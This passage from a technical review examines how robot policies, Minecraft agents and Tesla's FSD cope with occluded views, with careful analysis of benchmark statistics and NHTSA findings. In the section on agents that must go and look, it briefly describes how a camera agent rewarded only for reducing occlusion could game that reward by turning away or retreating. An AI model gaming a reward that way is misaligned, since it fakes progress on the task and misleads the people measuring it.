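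The generated image contains no information about the current scene beyond what the outside camera recorded. It adds a prediction, learned from thousands of paired images, of what usually lies behind an obstacle. That prediction has some value to other policies too. When Li and colleagues gave the generated images to UniVLA, its success rate rose from 55.3% to 62.0%, a borderline statistically significant difference with 400 attempts per condition.

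In LIBERO, where objects start close to their usual places, a spatial prior of this kind is often right. Li and colleagues did not test VIM with a bowl hidden in an unusual place. In that case, the generated view might show a bowl where there is none.

### Generating views from an imaginary camera

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AWAM*, extend the idea from one generated image to a whole camera path. Their system works as follows:

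1. It uses colour images and depth readings from both cameras at the start of the attempt to build a cloud of coloured points in space.
2. It predicts a path along which a camera would get a better look at what the task requires, having learned from the movements of wrist cameras in demonstrations.
3. It picks 21 viewpoints on that path and draws the point cloud as it would appear from each. These drawings have holes wherever no camera saw a surface, covering 39% of the image on average in LIBERO-Occ.
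4. A video-generating model fills the holes, and the system compresses the result into a memory that it keeps for the whole attempt.

The robot never follows the path. It acts on live images from both cameras and consults the memory.

AWAM succeeded in 75.9% of the 2,000 LIBERO-Occ scenes, compared with 74.0% for VIM, 73.0% for FastWAM, 70.0% for π0 and 67.4% for another WAM called Motus. All five used the real wrist camera, so their scores are not comparable with the one-camera results. AWAM's 1.9-point lead over VIM could be due to chance. On the ten long tasks, FastWAM did better than AWAM (44.2% against 41.0%). Geng and colleagues point out that the memory describes the scene as it was at the start and goes out of date once the robot has moved things.

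Their comparisons of reduced versions are more informative than the ranking:

| Version of AWAM | Success |
|---|---|
| Live images only | 64.4% |
| Learned path, holes left unfilled | 69.0% |
| Viewpoints spread evenly around the scene, holes filled | 70.2% |
| Complete system | 75.9% |

Filling the holes added 6.9 points, and choosing the viewpoints well added 5.7. But the policy without the memory was weaker than plain π0, so most of the 11.5-point gain only brought it level with other policies.

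Geng and colleagues also ran 90 trials per policy on a real arm, with an apple partly hidden in a box, a bottle in clutter and a block behind a box. AWAM succeeded in 85 and π0 in 66. They did not run the same tasks with a clear view, so the results compare the two policies in these scenes but don't measure how much the obstructions lowered either policy's success rate.

### A real arm and a partly hidden target

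Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran both conditions in *Mind-VLA*. They trained their policy to predict actions and also to represent the full three-dimensional shape of the object named in the instruction, so that it might infer a whole banana from the visible part. The control policy had the same architecture and training goals, except that one goal used the geometry of the whole scene instead of the target object's.

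In the obstructed condition, a physical object blocked about 25% of the target, and a trial counted as a failure if the arm touched that object. Each task result in the table comes from 30 trials, so each average comes from 90 trials.

| Task | Mind-VLA, clear | Mind-VLA, obstructed | Control, clear | Control, obstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 70% | 57% | 63% | 27% |
| Pick up a potato | 57% | 43% | 37% | 20% |
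| Close a drawer | 73% | 63% | 70% | 37% |
| Average | 67% | 54% | 57% | 28% |

When the target is obstructed, Mind-VLA scores 26 points higher than its control, far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. The evidence that obstruction hurts Mind-VLA less than the control is weaker. Mind-VLA lost 13 points and the control lost 29, but each loss is a difference between two noisy averages, and the gap of about 16 points has a typical error of about 10.

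A drop in percentage points can also understate the harm to a policy that starts from a low score. OpenVLA fell from 28% to 7% on the same tasks. It lost 21 points, fewer than the control, but that was three quarters of its successes, while the control lost half.

Because contact counts as failure, the test requires a policy both to find the target and to steer around the obstacle. Separate counts of collisions and missed grasps would show which of these the extra training improved. Both policies did better than those in the physical trials of *LIBERO-VPro*, which succeeded at most three times in ten when the target was hidden from the outside camera, but here only a quarter of the banana was hidden.

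### Agents that must go and look

When a mug hides a bowl from a robot's fixed outside camera, the robot can't lean to one side as a person would, but it could raise its wrist camera to look over the mug. The LIBERO demonstrations are unlikely to teach it to do this, since the people who recorded them could see the bowl.

In *Occlusion Avoidance in a Simulated Environment Using Reinforcement Learning*, Szemenyei and Szántó (2023) built an early test of whether an agent can move a camera around three overlapping objects until none hides another. They had to confine the camera to a sphere around the objects and keep it facing them. Otherwise, the agent could have removed all the occlusion by turning away or retreating until the objects were smaller than a pixel. Rewarding an agent only for reducing occlusion is therefore risky, and success at a task that requires seeing the objects is a safer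 measure.

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests active search on a much larger scale in Minecraft, a game in which valuable ores are buried underground. Agents based on language models usually play it through ready-made tools. The tool for mining diamonds looks up the nearest diamond in the game's data, even if it is hidden behind solid rock, and takes the agent there, so a high score doesn't show that the agent can search.

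Yi and colleagues compared two versions of the same tools. The open version uses everything in the part of the world that the game has loaded, while the sight-limited version uses only what has been in the agent's line of sight or what the agent has found out through its own actions. Each model played 50 one-hour games per version, in ten worlds.

Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of games with the open tools and in 32% to 40% with the sight-limited tools. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached a diamond in 72% of its sight-limited games but reached obsidian, the next hidden resource, in only 12%, compared with 82% with the open tools.

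The two versions also differ in range and in how long the tools store what the agent saw. To isolate the effect of occlusion, Yi and colleagues removed only the line-of-sight test from the sight-limited version. One model's diamond rate then rose from 32% to 86%, close to the 90% it reached with the open tools.

They also ran the same model on separate stages of the game. In stages with nothing hidden to find, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with the sight-limited tools and 149 with the open ones. In stages that required finding something hidden, it succeeded in 41 attempts with the sight-limited tools and 125 with the open ones. The stages with nothing hidden serve as a matched control, since they show that the restriction made almost no difference when there was nothing to search for.

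Thirty people did the same task, which gives an estimate of the best achievable score. They used the same tools and the same sight-limited information as the model, drawn as a 3D scene, and 22 of them found a diamond in time. The model succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts. The information was therefore sufficient, at least for a good searcher, but the model did not use it as well as people did.

EviCraft tests where an agent looks more than how well it sees, because the sight-limited tools cover all directions at once and identify every block correctly. Narrowing their view to a 110-degree cone, which is closer to a real camera's view, reduced the same model's diamond rate from 32% to 10%.

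This experiment needs an obstruction with a position in the world, such as the rock, so that the agent benefits from choosing where to go. If a black patch instead covers the left half of every frame, the agent can turn until the diamond falls in the right half, but walking and digging have no effect on the patch. A mask that follows the diamond hides it from every viewpoint, which makes searching pointless.

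### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

Vehicles on public roads encounter obstructions that testers did not design. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and requires a person to supervise it. In one of the crashes, in Rimrock, Arizona, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old woman who had left her vehicle after an earlier collision, according to CBT News' *NHTSA probes Tesla's FSD software amid safety concerns*.

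By March 2026 the count had reached nine crashes, and NHTSA published its preliminary findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection system might have affected three of the nine crashes.

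NHTSA then opened an engineering analysis, a second and closer stage of investigation, which covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles and adds six incidents that may be related. Opening this stage is not a finding that the vehicles are defective.

Unlike a mug in front of a bowl, glare and fog degrade much of the image at once, so heavy blur or noise over the whole frame resembles them more closely than a black square does. A dirty lens is closer to the masks used in most experiments, but it is only a minor part of this case. In its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla about a December 2024 update that, according to its release notes, improved camera cleaning and the handling of occlusions.

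FSD allegedly fails to detect when it can't see and to warn the driver in time. The robot benchmarks don't measure this. A policy that stopped and signalled that it had lost sight of the bowl would score the same as one that knocked the bowl off the table. For any agent with a human supervisor, testers could also record how often and how early the agent raises an alarm under the mask, and how often it raises one with a clear view.

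### What crash records leave out

Nine crashes are enough to establish that this kind of failure happens on real roads. Like a harmful mask found by search, each crash shows that a failure is possible, however many other journeys are safe. The crash records can also show what the system detected and when it warned the driver, which a success rate does not.

The nine crashes alone aren't enough to calculate how often FSD fails in poor visibility, because that also requires the number of miles it drove in such conditions. Nine crashes in 10 million miles of glare and fog would be about one per million miles, while nine in a billion would be about one per 110 million. Even if the mileage were known exactly, the rate would be uncertain, because a count of nine is consistent with a true average anywhere from about four to 17.

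Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Crash records also omit the times when FSD drove through fog safely or the supervising driver braked in time.

The records also do not establish that poor visibility caused a given crash, or that a person would have avoided it. Sun glare troubled the human driver in Rimrock too, according to CBT News.

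In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by driving mode and vehicle model. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) later extended the deadline for eight other answers to 23 September, but the mileage remained due on 12 August.

Such figures would give a crash rate per mile for FSD as a whole, but not the rate in glare or fog, because monthly totals don't show driving conditions. An analyst would need to match each journey with weather records and the angle of the sun. The analyst could then compare clear and overcast days on the same stretches of road at the same hours, for both FSD and human drivers, which would come close to a matched control.
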